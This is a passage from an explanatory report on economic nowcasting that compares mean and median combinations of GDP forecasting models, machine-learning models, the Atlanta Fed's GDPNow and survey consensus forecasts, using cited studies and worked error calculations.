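For nowcasts two quarters beyond the latest GDP figure, the method also leaves out neighbouring quarters. It combines the models' errors in the inner sum, so it accounts for how they are related. Two copies of the same equation would share a weight instead of each getting its own. Schwarzmüller made nowcasts at twelve dates in each of the three periods, and these weights beat the mean in 35 of the 36 comparisons. This is strong evidence against always using equal weights, although it comes from one dataset of revised figures.

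### One large model in US recessions

All the pools so far combine models that use one indicator or a few factors. A forecaster can also put many indicators into a single equation. *Assessing Nowcast Accuracy of US GDP Growth in Real Time* (Siliverstovs, 2017) compares the two approaches over 107 quarters, from 1985 to 2011, using the data as they stood on each date. Its twelve monthly indicators include payrolls, retail sales, housing starts and surveys of manufacturers.

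The large model, which comes from earlier work by Carriero and colleagues, has up to 34 coefficients. A Bayesian method pulls them towards zero unless the data strongly support a larger value, which helps keep the model from fitting noise. Siliverstovs scored the 93 quarters of expansion separately from the 14 quarters of recession. The table gives RMSEs, in percentage points at an annual rate, for nowcasts made in the first week after the quarter ended.

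| | Expansions | Recessions |
|---|---|---|
| Autoregression | 1.69 | 3.73 |
| Best single-indicator model in recessions (survey of orders) | 1.59 | 2.37 |
| Mean of single-indicator models | 1.59 | 3.22 |
| One model with five indicators | 1.57 | 1.84 |
| One model with twelve indicators | 1.63 | 1.56 |

In expansions, the methods had similar errors, and the mean did slightly better than the twelve-indicator model. In recessions, the mean's error was about twice the large model's. The 14 recession quarters make up 13% of the test but account for 38% of the mean's total squared error, compared with 12% of the large model's. Siliverstovs also tried weights that favour the models with the lowest recent errors, but this lowered the combination's recession RMSE only to 2.92.

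Satopää's argument about separate pieces of news helps explain the gap. If falling orders and falling payrolls each imply that GDP will shrink by 1%, together they may point to a much larger fall, but the mean and median of the two nowcasts are still −1%.

Over the whole test, the large model had an RMSE of 1.62 and the mean had 1.89. A forecaster could therefore have done better by using the large model throughout, without having to recognize a recession as it began. However, Carriero and colleagues published their model after the test period, when they already knew which indicators had mattered in 2008.

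The result is a reason to build a median nowcast from equations that each contain several indicators. The Portuguese lab's equations have five to seven explanatory variables, so each can respond to a fall in both production and sentiment. No equation in a pool of 39 single-indicator equations can do this.

Single-indicator models can also be misleading after a recession. In Siliverstovs's test, the model with housing starts had an RMSE of 2.64 in recessions, far better than the autoregression's 3.73. In expansions its RMSE was 2.00, worse than the autoregression's 1.69. A forecaster who adopted the model because it did well in the crisis would have badly underestimated growth after 2009.

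### Machine-learning models and the pandemic

Two recent studies compare combinations with machine-learning models over periods that include the pandemic. In the IMF working paper *GDP Nowcasting Performance of Traditional Econometric Models vs Machine-Learning Algorithms*, Akepanidtaworn and Akepanidtaworn (2025) tested seven econometric and eleven machine-learning models in six countries. They re-estimated the models every quarter from the start of 2018 to early 2024, assuming that all the monthly data for the quarter were available.

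Their table includes four combinations. Each combines the lasso, a regression that sets the coefficients of unhelpful indicators to zero, with one or two nonlinear methods such as decision trees or neural networks. The RMSEs below are in percentage points, rounded to whole numbers as in the original. The benchmark is an ARIMA model, which uses only past GDP.

| | Benchmark | Bridge equation | Best single model | Best combination |
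|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 6 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| France | 6 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| India | 8 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Mauritius | 8 | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| Türkiye | 5 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Vietnam | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

No combination clearly beat the best single model in any country, and none clearly beat the bridge equation. But the combinations contain only machine-learning models, and most of the nonlinear ones were less accurate than the lasso. These results are therefore not a fair test of pooling several good bridge equations.

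The best single model was also chosen in hindsight from eighteen candidates. The econometric models may have had a further advantage, because Akepanidtaworn and Akepanidtaworn selected their indicators partly by judgement and partly by lowest RMSE. If that RMSE came from the test quarters, the bridge equation looks more accurate than it would have been in real use.

For 2020–2022, they report that every model and combination did worse than the benchmark in India, Mauritius and Vietnam. That would be a clear case of all the models failing at the same time, but the reported figures are inconsistent. India's bridge equation has an RMSE of 3 points over all 25 quarters and 10 points over the 12 of them that fall in the pandemic. Its squared errors would then total about 1,200 for those 12 quarters but only 225 for all 25. At least one set of figures must be wrong or come from a different calculation,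 so the pandemic results are weak evidence, and the table above should also be read with some caution.

*Opening the Black Box* (Attolico, 2025), a doctoral thesis on Singapore, tests nine machine-learning models on the 26 quarters from the start of 2017 to mid-2023, using about 70 variables. Attolico combined the six models that a statistical test could not distinguish from the best. Three are regressions that shrink their coefficients (lasso, ridge and elastic net), two condense the variables into a few factors (principal component regression and partial least squares), and one is a neural network (a gated recurrent unit). The table gives RMSEs relative to a random-walk forecast, which repeats the previous quarter's growth.

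| | 2017–2019 | 2020 | 2021 to mid-2023 | Whole test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasso | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.43 |
| Ridge | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.62 | 0.28 |
| Elastic net | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.51 | 0.25 |
| Principal component regression | 0.31 | 0.09 | 0.71 | 0.28 |
| Partial least squares | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.58 | 0.28 |
| Neural network | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Mean of the six | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.52 | 0.25 |

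Choosing a single model by its past accuracy would have worked poorly here. Based on 2017–2019, a forecaster would have picked the lasso, which was slightly more accurate than the neural network. In 2020 the lasso's RMSE was 2.6 times the mean's. A forecaster who then switched to principal component regression, the best model of 2020, would have had the least accurate of the six from 2021 onwards. The mean was not the best in any of the three periods, but over the whole test it tied with the elastic net, the best single model in hindsight.

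This is the insurance that Hendry and Clements describe. The test that selected the six models appears to have used their errors from the same quarters, which would have helped the combination. Combining also did not prevent large errors, as the mean's MAE rose from 0.53 points in 2017–2019 to 1.42 in 2020 and was still 1.19 afterwards. A random walk was easy to beat in 2020 because growth swung so sharply from one quarter to the next.

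Attolico also tried adaptive weights, which favour the models with the smallest recent errors. These appear very accurate in 2020, with a relative RMSE of 0.05, but they seem to have used information that no forecaster had at the time. The neural network's weight fell from 0.49 in the first quarter of 2020 to zero in the second, when GDP collapsed, and the lasso's fell from 0.34 to zero. A forecaster could have made these changes only after seeing the second-quarter figure. The simple mean avoids this problem because its weights are fixed. Attolico did not test the median.

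The pandemic shock was so large that forecasters could not solve the problem by choosing between models or averages. They had fitted their equations to ordinary recessions and had no past lockdown from which to estimate how shop closures, travel bans and government support would affect GDP. Akepanidtaworn and Akepanidtaworn note that the New York Fed stopped publishing its nowcast for a time.

### GDPNow against the survey consensus

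The best evidence for a single model comes from GDPNow. The Atlanta Fed has stored its nowcasts since August 2011, and all of them were made before the official figures came out, so hindsight can't improve the record. In 2016 the Atlanta Fed compared GDPNow's nowcasts with the average forecast in the Wall Street Journal's survey of economists, made at about the same date. GDPNow's mean absolute error was 0.56 percentage points, at an annual rate, compared with 0.60 for the survey average.

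This was surprising because averages of forecasters usually beat most individuals. After adjusting for which quarters each economist had answered, the Atlanta Fed found that GDPNow was more accurate than 43 of the 49 economists. It also disagreed with the consensus more than 45 of them did. Among the economists, those who disagreed more with the consensus tended to be less accurate.

Newer figures come from *Forecasting Challenges in Turbulent Times* (2025) by Higgins, who works on GDPNow at the Atlanta Fed. The paper compares GDPNow with the consensus of Blue Chip Economic Indicators, a monthly survey of about 50 forecasters. The comparison uses forecasts made 20 days before the GDP release and excludes 2020, as well as a few quarters whose release included an annual revision or followed a government shutdown.

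| | GDPNow, MAE | Consensus, MAE |
|---|---|---|
| 2011–2016 (Wall Street Journal survey) | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| 2014–2019 (Blue Chip) | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| 2021 to mid-2025 (Blue Chip) | 0.62 | 1.12 |

GDPNow's advantage over the consensus has grown, but the size of the improvement is uncertain because the samples are small (16 and 17 quarters) and the survey and the selection of quarters changed after the 2016 comparison. Oddly, GDPNow's final nowcasts were less accurate than those it made 20 days before the release. The final nowcasts had mean absolute errors of 0.49 in 2014–2019 and 0.65 from 2021, but still beat the consensus in both periods.

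A forecaster in 2016 could have picked GDPNow on its record and would have done well with it after 2020. It is a rare case of a model chosen on its record that later beat a combination, probably because it nowcasts 13 GDP components using many of the same monthly series that BEA uses. For example, price-adjusted monthly construction spending has a correlation of 0.97 with the official figures for most business investment in structures. Few small regressions for total GDP can use series that match their target so closely.

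GDPNow also combines forecasts internally, so it is a single model only in the sense that one system publishes one number. For most components, it averages a bridge-equation nowcast and a forecast from a model of past quarterly GDP data, with weights that depend on past accuracy. In early October 2025, the weights for business structures were 0.88 on the bridge equations and 0.12 on the quarterly model.

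Since GDPNow and the consensus make different errors, averaging the two might seem better still. Let the better forecast have an RMSE of σ₁, and the worse one an RMSE of σ₂ = r · σ₁, with errors centred on zero and a correlation of ρ. The average of the two has a mean squared error of

σ₁² · (1 + r² + 2ρr) / 4

This is lower than σ₁² only if

r² + 2ρr < 3

If the ratio of RMSEs is about the same as the ratio of MAEs, r was 1.07 in the 2016 comparison, and averaging would have helped at any error correlation below 0.86. For 2014–2019, r was 1.54, and the correlation would have had to be below 0.20. From 2021, r was 1.81, and the correlation would have had to be negative. Forecasters' errors for US growth are usually strongly and positively correlated, so an equal-weight average of GDPNow and the consensus would probably have been less accurate than GDPNow alone in recent years. Equal weights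 are good protection when nobody knows which model is better, but they reduce accuracy when one model is much better and stays that way.

### Gold imports in early 2025

The first quarter of 2025 showed the risk of relying on even a very good model. Businesses rushed to import goods before expected tariffs, and gold imports surged in January. GDPNow subtracts imports from growth, as the national accounts do, because imports are not domestic production. Imported goods normally also show up in consumption, investment or inventories, so much of the effect on GDP cancels. But BEA leaves investment gold out of GDP. The trade data GDPNow used included that gold, so the model subtracted imports that should not have counted.

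By early April, the Atlanta Fed had introduced a version of GDPNow that adjusted for gold. The standard version's final error for the quarter was its largest since 2020. The adjusted version missed by less, but Higgins still calls its error noteworthy. A surge in imports of medicines also contributed to the error. BEA used its judgement to raise its estimate of inventories to account for those imports, but GDPNow relied on the Census Bureau's inventory data, which did not show the increase.

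It is unclear which version Higgins used for the first quarter of 2025 in the averages above, but the choice hardly affects the ranking. The averages cover 17 quarters, so a one-point difference in a single quarter changes the MAE by only about 0.06, and GDPNow's lead over the consensus was 0.50. The choice would have mattered much more to someone who needed a number for that quarter.

The error was hard to prevent using the model's past record, because it contained no comparable surge in gold imports. Comparing GDPNow with models that treat imports differently would have made the error easier to notice. Higgins gives an example from September 2025, when new trade data showed another rise in imports. GDPNow's estimate of the contribution from net exports fell from 0.69 to 0.24 percentage points. The New York Fed's factor model raised its growth nowcast slightly on the same news, because imports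 usually rise when the economy is growing.

Taking the median of forecasts from models that add up GDP components and models that don't gives some protection against a distortion in the trade data, as long as most of the models do not subtract gold imports from GDP. If three of five models add up components using the same trade figures, the median may include the whole error, much as it would with three copies of one equation.

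## Does the median or the mean win on real forecasts?

Economists have compared the mean and the median in several tests on real forecasts, some from models and others from people. Most tests scored forecasts by squared error, but the choice of score probably has little effect on the ranking. If errors are normal, squared and absolute error rank the mean and the median in the same order. When a pool contains outliers, squaring gives more weight to the rare quarters in which the mean does badly, so squared error doesn't obviously favour the mean.

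### Pools of linear models

Stock and Watson (2004), in *Combination Forecasts of Output Growth in a Seven-Country Data Set*, forecast output growth from quarterly data for 1959–1999, with up to 73 predictors per country. Forecasts from single predictors were unstable over time and across countries, and on average had larger squared errors than an autoregression. Combinations of these forecasts, including the mean, the median and a trimmed mean, often did better than the autoregression. The most successful combinations, such as the mean, were the least sensitive to each model's recent accuracy. The median ignores past accuracy too, so this result favours simple rules in general but is little help in choosing between the mean and the median.

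Clark and McCracken (2007) provide a closer comparison in *Averaging Forecasts from VARs with Uncertain Instabilities*. They also combined models and scored the forecasts by squared error. Nearly all of their 50 models were versions of a vector autoregression (VAR), a small system in which output, inflation and a short-term interest rate each depend on past values of all three. The versions differed in the number of lags, the years of data used and how they allowed for shifts in the economy. Clark and McCracken forecast US data from 1970 to 2005 using the GDP figures available at the time of each forecast, and took the second published estimate of GDP as the actual value.

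The table gives the RMSE of their GDP growth forecasts relative to that of an autoregression with two lags. The trimmed mean leaves out the five highest and five lowest of the 50 forecasts. "Next year" means growth over the four quarters after the current one.

| | Mean | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970–1984, current quarter | 0.944 | 0.948 | 0.937 |
| 1970–1984, next quarter | 0.877 | 0.884 | 0.879 |
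| 1970–1984, next year | 0.836 | 0.848 | 0.867 |
| 1985–2005, current quarter | 1.049 | 1.050 | 1.042 |
| 1985–2005, next quarter | 1.060 | 1.062 | 1.076 |
| 1985–2005, next year | 0.962 | 0.972 | 0.991 |

For the current quarter, the median was slightly more accurate than the mean in both periods. It also did slightly better when the models used consumer prices instead of the GDP price index. But the difference was only about 0.03 percentage points of annualized growth in the first period and 0.01 in the second. For the next year, the mean's RMSE was 3–4% lower than the median's.

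The models behind these current-quarter forecasts used data only up to the previous quarter and no monthly indicators of GDP, so the forecasts are not quite nowcasts of the kind a bridge equation produces. After 1985, neither combination beat the autoregression for the current quarter.

Clark and McCracken also ranked 38 methods in each of 144 comparisons, covering output, inflation and interest rates at several horizons. The mean had an average rank of 14.5, the median 15.2 and the two trimmed means 13.8 and 13.9. For output and inflation, the mean ranked ahead of the median in 1970–1984 (13.4 against 16.3) but behind it in 1985–2005 (16.6 against 15.1).

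The best method, the mean of only two forecasts, had an average rank of 6.4. One forecast came from a model that used only the series' own past, and the other from a VAR that measured inflation and the interest rate relative to a slow-moving inflation trend. Changing which forecasts were averaged made far more difference than switching between the mean and the median of all 50.

The test by Chan and colleagues on 215 monthly US series, described earlier, is more relevant to bridge equations when limited to the 21 linear methods in their pool of 49. Among these, the mean beat the median even without a cap on absurd forecasts. Its squared error relative to an autoregression was 0.978 at one month, against 0.988 for the median, and 0.849 against 0.877 at twelve months. The mean also did better in the German and euro-area tests of small regressions, so the evidence from linear models tends to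 favour it, though its advantage is usually small.

### The test on US services spending

In *Combination nowcasts of advance estimates of private consumption of services*, Chen and Hood, two economists at the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), used data for 2009–2018 to test whether nowcasts could reduce revisions to BEA's advance estimate of consumer spending on services. They combined bridge equations with factor models and measured performance by the root mean squared revision, so this is another test that uses model forecasts and squared error.

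Chen and Hood nowcast 85 detailed series, such as motor vehicle rental, and combined 12 forecasts for each. At least one method improved on the Bureau of Economic Analysis's existing procedure for 69 of the series, and they counted which method came first for each of these.

| Best method | Series |
|---|---|
| Mean or median | 34 |
| A single model | 26 |
| Weights based on fit or past errors | 9 |

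The mean and the median were counted together, so the result can't show which is better. It does support using one of them instead of estimated weights. But a single model came first for more than a third of the improved series, although a forecaster would have had to know in advance which series those were to benefit from this.

### When models produce absurd nowcasts

*Forecast Combination and Interpretability Using Random Subspace* (Kozyrev, 2024) makes the strongest case for the median among model forecasts. It pools 117 nowcasts of US GDP, each based on a different monthly indicator. For each nowcast, Kozyrev forecast the ratio of the indicator to GDP, then divided the indicator's known value by the forecast ratio. The ratio forecasts came from a simple neural network that averages past values, giving more weight to those that followed similar patterns.

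This procedure can produce very inaccurate nowcasts when an indicator changes for reasons unrelated to output. For example, if bank reserves suddenly double and the forecast ratio stays the same, the nowcast of GDP doubles too. For the first quarter of 2023, most of the growth nowcasts were plausible, but a few were hundreds of percentage points away from zero. These outliers made the mean of all the nowcasts useless, so Kozyrev used the median as the benchmark combination.

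The test covered 138 quarters, from the end of 1988 to early 2023, and assumed that all three months of each indicator were available. The median's MAE was about 70% of a one-lag autoregression's, and its RMSE was about 43%. The large difference between these ratios is probably due to the pandemic and the financial crisis, when the autoregression made some enormous errors.

Kozyrev then tried a method called random subspace regression:

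1. Pick k of the nowcasts at random.
2. Regress GDP growth on those k nowcasts by ordinary least squares.
3. Use the regression to make a new nowcast.
4. Repeat with other random picks and average the results.

A single regression on more than a hundred nowcasts would require estimating far too many coefficients. Each small regression has only k coefficients plus a constant, and averaging the results reduces the estimation noise.

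| | MAE relative to the autoregression | RMSE relative to the autoregression |
|---|---|---|
| Median, lowest value among four versions | 0.696 | 0.426 |
| Random subspace, k = 5 | 0.570 | 0.334 |
| Random subspace, k = 10 | 0.556 | 0.299 |
| Random subspace, k = 20 | 0.581 | 0.332 |

With k = 10, the method's MAE was 20% below the median's and its RMSE was 30% below. One likely reason is that the regressions can correct errors the nowcasts share. If most of the nowcasts are usually 0.2 points too low, the constant can add 0.2. The weights also don't have to add to one, so the result, unlike the mean or the median, can lie above the highest nowcast or below the lowest.

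The size of the gain is less certain, because Kozyrev ran dozens of versions and ranked them by their errors in the test, and the table shows some of the best. The method also needs a long record of nowcasts from every model, which a lab that keeps adding equations won't have. With only six models, picking subsets at random would help little. A trimmed mean would have been another useful comparison.

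### The Philadelphia Fed's panel of forecasters

The Philadelphia Fed has always used the median as the headline figure of its Survey of Professional Forecasters, because a few extreme answers could distort the mean. It later tested whether the median was more accurate than the mean. The test combined forecasts from about 40 people in each survey and measured accuracy by squared error.

It used the Diebold–Mariano test, which asks whether one forecast's lead over another is larger than chance would explain. For each quarter t, take the difference between the two forecasts' losses:

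d(t) = L(error of the mean) − L(error of the median)

L can be the absolute error, the squared error or another measure of loss. The test statistic for T quarters is

DM = d̄ / √(V / T)

where d̄ is the average of the differences. V is their variance plus twice the covariances between differences one or more quarters apart. These covariances matter because a lead in one quarter may carry over into the next, in which case the quarters contain less independent information than their number suggests. If the two forecasts are equally accurate and the sample is long, DM approximately follows a standard normal distribution. It then falls outside ±1.645 about 10% of the time and outside ±1.96 about 5% of the time.

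The test compares the two forecasts in the same quarters, so an error that both share largely cancels in d(t). This makes the test far more sensitive than comparing two separate averages.

The Philadelphia Fed ran 420 of these tests at the 10% level. They covered six variables, five forecast horizons (the current quarter and the next four), up to four versions of the official figure, and four periods between 1968 and 2016. The table shows the number of significant differences.

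| Variable | Mean better | Median better |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal GDP | 24 | 2 |
| GDP price index | 21 | 0 |
| Industrial production | 12 | 0 |
| Real GDP | 8 | 5 |
| Unemployment rate | 0 | 4 |
| Housing starts | 4 | 14 |
| All | 69 | 25 |

If the mean and the median were equally accurate, 420 tests at the 10% level would produce about 42 significant differences by chance, or 21 in each direction. The median's 25 wins are close to 21, while the mean's 69 are well above it. However, the tests overlap heavily, because 2005–2016 is part of 1991–2016, which is part of the full sample, and different releases of the same GDP figure are usually similar. A few good quarters for the mean could therefore produce many of its wins.

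For real GDP, the result also depended on the period. All four significant differences in 1968–1990 favoured the mean, and both in 2005–2016 favoured the median. The gaps were small, usually less than 5% of the RMSE. The Philadelphia Fed kept the median because it sacrifices little accuracy and protects against typing errors in the forecasters' answers.

### Why people may produce more outliers

A panel of people is likely to produce more outliers than a set of similar linear regressions fitted to the same data. A forecaster can mistype a number, confuse quarterly with annual growth, forget to update an old answer or hold an unusual view of the economy.

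Even so, the mean did well in the Philadelphia survey. A large panel dilutes a single mistake. If one of 40 forecasters is 4 points too high, the mean rises by only 0.1 points, compared with 0.8 points in a pool of five. In the earlier calculation for large pools, the median beat the mean once about 2.7% of forecasts were outliers, with errors spread five times as widely as the rest. In a panel of 40, that is about one forecast per survey. The survey's staff also correct typing errors when they find them, though they say such cases are rare.

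The distinction between people and models shouldn't be overstated. Kozyrev's nowcasts and the neural networks that Chan and colleagues tested produced worse outliers than any economist is likely to submit. An unattended program can publish a growth rate of 300% that a person would normally catch.

### More wins but the same average error

Siqueira Neto and Fontanari used the same survey but scored absolute error as a percentage of the actual value. Each of their 15,455 contests covers one survey's forecasts of one indicator at one horizon. The median beat every participant in 2.6% of the contests and the mean in 1.5%, which seems hard to reconcile with their average errors, both about 20%.

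Most of this follows from the definition of beating everyone, which is that no participant was closer to the outcome. Siqueira Neto and Fontanari's median is always one participant's own forecast, because they take the upper of the two middle values when the number of forecasts is even. The median therefore beats everyone whenever that participant is the closest or tied for closest. The mean usually falls between two forecasts, and it beats everyone only if neither of them is closer to the outcome.

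Suppose five people forecast growth of 1.8, 1.9, 2.0, 2.1 and 2.3%. The median is 2.0 and the mean is 2.02. None of the five forecasts is closer than the median if growth turns out to be between 1.95 and 2.05, a range of 0.10 points. None is closer than the mean if growth is between 2.01 and 2.06, a range of 0.05 points. The median's range is twice as wide, even though the errors of the median and mean never differ by more than 0.02 points.

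This two-to-one advantage holds when the forecasts near the middle are evenly spaced, as rounded forecasts often are. It shrinks when the spacing is irregular, because the mean is then more likely to land in a wide gap. In the data, the ratio is 2.6 to 1.5, or about 1.7.

The surveys had 35 participants on average, so a participant picked at random would win about 1 in 35 contests, or 2.9%. The person in the middle of the panel wins slightly less often, at 2.6%. This makes sense if forecasters share a large common error, because the winner is then often someone at the edge of the panel.

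The median and the mean were almost equally accurate. The median was closer in 50.4% of the contests, and even if all the contests were independent, chance would typically move this figure by 0.4 points in either direction. The average error was 19% for the median and 20% for the mean, each with a margin of one point, and the correlation between the two sets of errors was 0.98.

The averages also depend heavily on a minority of contests. Both methods missed by less than 5% in 58% of the contests, so the error in the other 42% must have averaged more than 35%. Many of those contests probably involved inflation or interest rates close to zero, where a small miss is a large percentage error. In a few contests the mean was far off and the median was close, which is the protection against outliers that the Philadelphia Fed wanted, but these contests were too rare to change the average much.

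### How many quarters would settle it?

This evidence is weaker than the number of contests suggests, because the contests are not independent. They come from about 209 quarterly surveys, and a recession affects most of the 20 indicators and several horizons at once. A test on one country's GDP provides even less evidence.

In the running example of five models with normal errors and no outliers, the mean's MAE is about 0.005 points lower than the median's. In a single quarter, the difference between their absolute errors varies much more, with a standard deviation of about 0.07 points. Suppose a forecaster wants an 80% chance of detecting the mean's lead at the 5% significance level. The required number of quarters is

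T = [(1.96 + 0.84) × 0.07 / 0.005]² ≈ 1,540

The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection, called the test's power. The result is about 385 years of data. If the differences in consecutive quarters had a correlation of 0.2 that faded geometrically over longer gaps, it would take about 2,300 quarters, or 575 years.

With fewer quarters, the less accurate method can easily come out ahead.

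| Quarters in the test | Chance that the median has the lower MAE | Chance of detecting the mean's lead |
|---|---|---|
| 72 | 27% | 9% |
| 193 | 16% | 17% |
| 400 | 8% | 30% |
| 1,540 | 0.3% | 80% |

The Portuguese test had 72 quarters, and the Philadelphia Fed's longest sample had 193. If Assunção and Fernandes had computed the mean of their nowcasts as well as the median, a small difference between the two would have been weak evidence that either was better. A test of 72 quarters can reliably detect only leads of about 0.023 points or more, which is over four times the lead in the example.

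Clark and McCracken make a similar point about comparisons with an autoregression. A method that is truly about 10% more accurate than the autoregression still has a good chance of losing to it in a sample of roughly 15 years. The gap between a mean and a median is usually much smaller than 10%, but their errors are more alike, which makes a given gap easier to detect.

A crisis makes short tests on squared error even less reliable. Suppose the mean and the median are 0.1 points apart and both are too high. In an ordinary quarter they might miss by 0.3 and 0.4 points, so their squared errors would differ by 0.07. In a pandemic quarter they might miss by 10.0 and 10.1 points, so their squared errors would differ by 2.01, and that one quarter would count as much as about 29 ordinary ones. The absolute errors differ by 0.1 in both cases, so a comparison of MAEs depends much less on which method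 happened to be closer in the crisis.

Testing many series together is a more realistic way to get enough data than waiting. If seven countries had separate pools of models with unrelated specific errors, each would need about 220 quarters, or 55 years. Chan and colleagues used 215 monthly series, which provide far more observations, although many of the series move together. They found that accuracy declined steadily from the mean to the median, and the larger sample makes this more convincing than a result for one country's GDP.

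A forecaster can also learn about outliers without comparing MAEs, by measuring how far each model's nowcast is from the rest of the pool. These distances are available before the official figure comes out, and six models nowcasting quarterly for ten years give 240 of them. If 5% of the nowcasts had errors drawn from a distribution with five times the usual standard deviation, about seven of the 240 would be more than three usual standard deviations from the centre of the pool. With normal errors alone, there would usually be one or none.

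## How many models are enough?

Adding another equation to a pool costs little, but each addition lowers the error of the mean nowcast by less than the one before. Suppose again that all the models are equally accurate and that their specific errors are independent. Averaging N models leaves the common error unchanged. The sum of their specific errors has N times the variance of one of them, and dividing that sum by N divides its variance by N². This leaves

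MSE of the mean nowcast = common variance + specific variance / N

The second model removes 1/2 of the specific variance, the third removes another 1/6, and the seventh removes only 1/42. In the running example, the common variance is 0.16 and the specific variance is 0.0625. The last column of the table shows how much of the possible reduction in MAE each pool achieves.

| Models | MAE of the mean | Share of the possible reduction |
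|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.376 | 0% |
| 2 | 0.349 | 48% |
| 3 | 0.339 | 65% |
| 6 | 0.329 | 82% |
| 12 | 0.324 | 91% |
| 30 | 0.321 | 96% |
| No limit | 0.319 | 100% |

Going from six models to thirty lowers the MAE by 0.008 points, less than a third of what the second model alone achieves.

### A larger common error flattens the curve

In the next table, a single model's accuracy stays at 0.376, and only the share of its squared error that is common to all the models varies.

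| Common share of squared error | Two models | Six | Thirty | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.266 | 0.154 | 0.069 | 0.000 |
| 50% | 0.326 | 0.287 | 0.271 | 0.266 |
| 72% (running example) | 0.349 | 0.329 | 0.321 | 0.319 |
| 90% | 0.367 | 0.360 | 0.358 | 0.357 |

With a common share of 90%, thirty models are barely better than two. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, express this as an exchange rate: a set of dependent sources is worth a smaller number of independent ones. For equally accurate models whose errors have a correlation of ρ, that smaller number is

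N / [1 + (N − 1) · ρ]

The effective number of independent models cannot exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between the models' errors. In the running example the limit is about 1.4, so no number of these models could match two equally good models with unrelated errors.

Survey data fit the formula well. Armstrong (2001) reports in *Combining Forecasts* that Batchelor and Dua (1995) combined 22 economists' forecasts of four US variables. Averaging two economists' forecasts lowered the MSE by 9.2% on average, and averaging ten lowered it by 16.4%. Under the formula, the reduction is (1 − ρ) · (1 − 1/N), so the 9.2% figure implies a correlation of about 0.82. With that correlation, averaging ten forecasts should lower the MSE by 16.6%, very close to the observed 16.4%. Adding the other twelve would lower it by only about one more percentage point.

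Even when the models in a pool differ in accuracy, the MSE of their mean depends only on the average variance of their errors and the average covariance between them. Käso (2020), in *About the theory of simple average forecast combinations*, calculates that with ten models, the average variance has a weight of 10% and the average covariance 90%. In a pool of that size, adding a model that makes different mistakes helps more than adding one that is slightly more accurate than the others.

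### Most of the gain comes from the first five

*Averages of Forecasts* (Makridakis and Winkler, 1983) is the classic test of how the number of methods affects the accuracy of an average. It averaged forecasts from different numbers of methods for the 1,001 series of the M-competition, a contest between methods that extrapolate a series from its own past. Averages of more methods were more accurate, and their accuracy depended less on which methods were included.

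Two later summaries of this result cite different numbers of models, but both fit the formula. Armstrong writes that five methods achieved most of the possible gain, while Clemen (1989), in *Combining forecasts*, attributes most of it to the first two or three. Under the formula, two models achieve half of the possible reduction in MSE, three achieve two thirds and five achieve four fifths.

Studies of human judgement suggest similar numbers. Ashton and Ashton found that combining four experts' forecasts of advertising pages in *Time* magazine reduced the error by about 3.5%, and that the gains after the fifth expert were small. Hogarth recommended between 6 and 20 forecasters, using more when they differ more. This agrees with the table above, where extra models help most when the common share is small. Armstrong recommends using at least five methods. All of this evidence is about averages,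 so it doesn't apply directly to the median.

### What is different about the median

With two models, the median equals the mean and offers no protection against a wild value. With three models it can withstand one wild value, and with five it can withstand two. With N models, the most it can withstand is the largest whole number below N/2. The table gives this number and the MAEs in the running example, with normal errors and no outliers.

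| Models | Wild values the median can withstand | MAE of the mean | MAE of the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.349 | 0.349 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.339 | 0.346 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.334 | 0.337 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.331 | 0.337 |
| 6 | 2 | 0.329 | 0.332 |
| 7 | 3 | 0.328 | 0.332 |
| 12 | 5 | 0.324 | 0.326 |
| 30 | 14 | 0.321 | 0.322 |

The median improves unevenly as models are added. A fourth or sixth model noticeably lowers its error because the median then averages the two middle nowcasts. A fifth or seventh hardly lowers the error, but it lets the median withstand one more extreme nowcast. A forecaster with five good models and no worries about outliers therefore has slightly more reason to add a sixth than a seventh.

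One extreme value can still shift the median, but only by a limited amount. If three models produce 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, the median is 0.3. If the first model fails and produces 3.0, the median rises to 0.5, and it would stay there even if the failed model produced 300. In a larger pool, the nowcasts near the median are usually closer together, so the shift is smaller.

If models fail independently, a small pool is already safe. Suppose each model has a 5% chance of a wild nowcast in any quarter. At least two of three models will then be wild together about once in 140 quarters, and at least three of five about once in 860. Using more than five models adds useful protection only if several can fail together and the additional models don't fail with them.

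### Near-copies and pooling in two steps

Suppose a forecaster has three equations. One uses a business survey and gives 0.1%, one uses industrial production and gives 0.4%, and one uses trade data and gives 0.5%. The forecaster then adds variants of the survey equation with different lags, and these give similar forecasts.

| Survey equations | Their nowcasts | Mean of all | Median of all | Median of the three group averages |
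|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.1, 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.0, 0.1, 0.2 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.0, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

The median of all the nowcasts falls from 0.4 to 0.1 although the forecaster has added no new data. The mean falls too, but by less.

Averaging the forecasts within each group, and then taking the median of those averages, prevents this. The two-step median is 0.4 in every row. It does worse if growth turns out to be 0.1%, as the survey equations forecast, but running the survey through five equations did not make it more likely to be right.

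The second step needs at least three groups, because with two the median is again just the mean. With three, the median can withstand the failure of only one group. The forecaster also has to decide what counts as a group, which is hard when equations share some indicators but not others, as the Portuguese lab's do.

The number of models can be very misleading when some belong to the same family. Suppose that in the running example, models in the same family share 80% of the variance of their specific errors. The mean nowcast of thirty models from three families of ten then has an MAE of 0.336. The mean nowcast of four models from four different families has a slightly lower MAE of 0.334.

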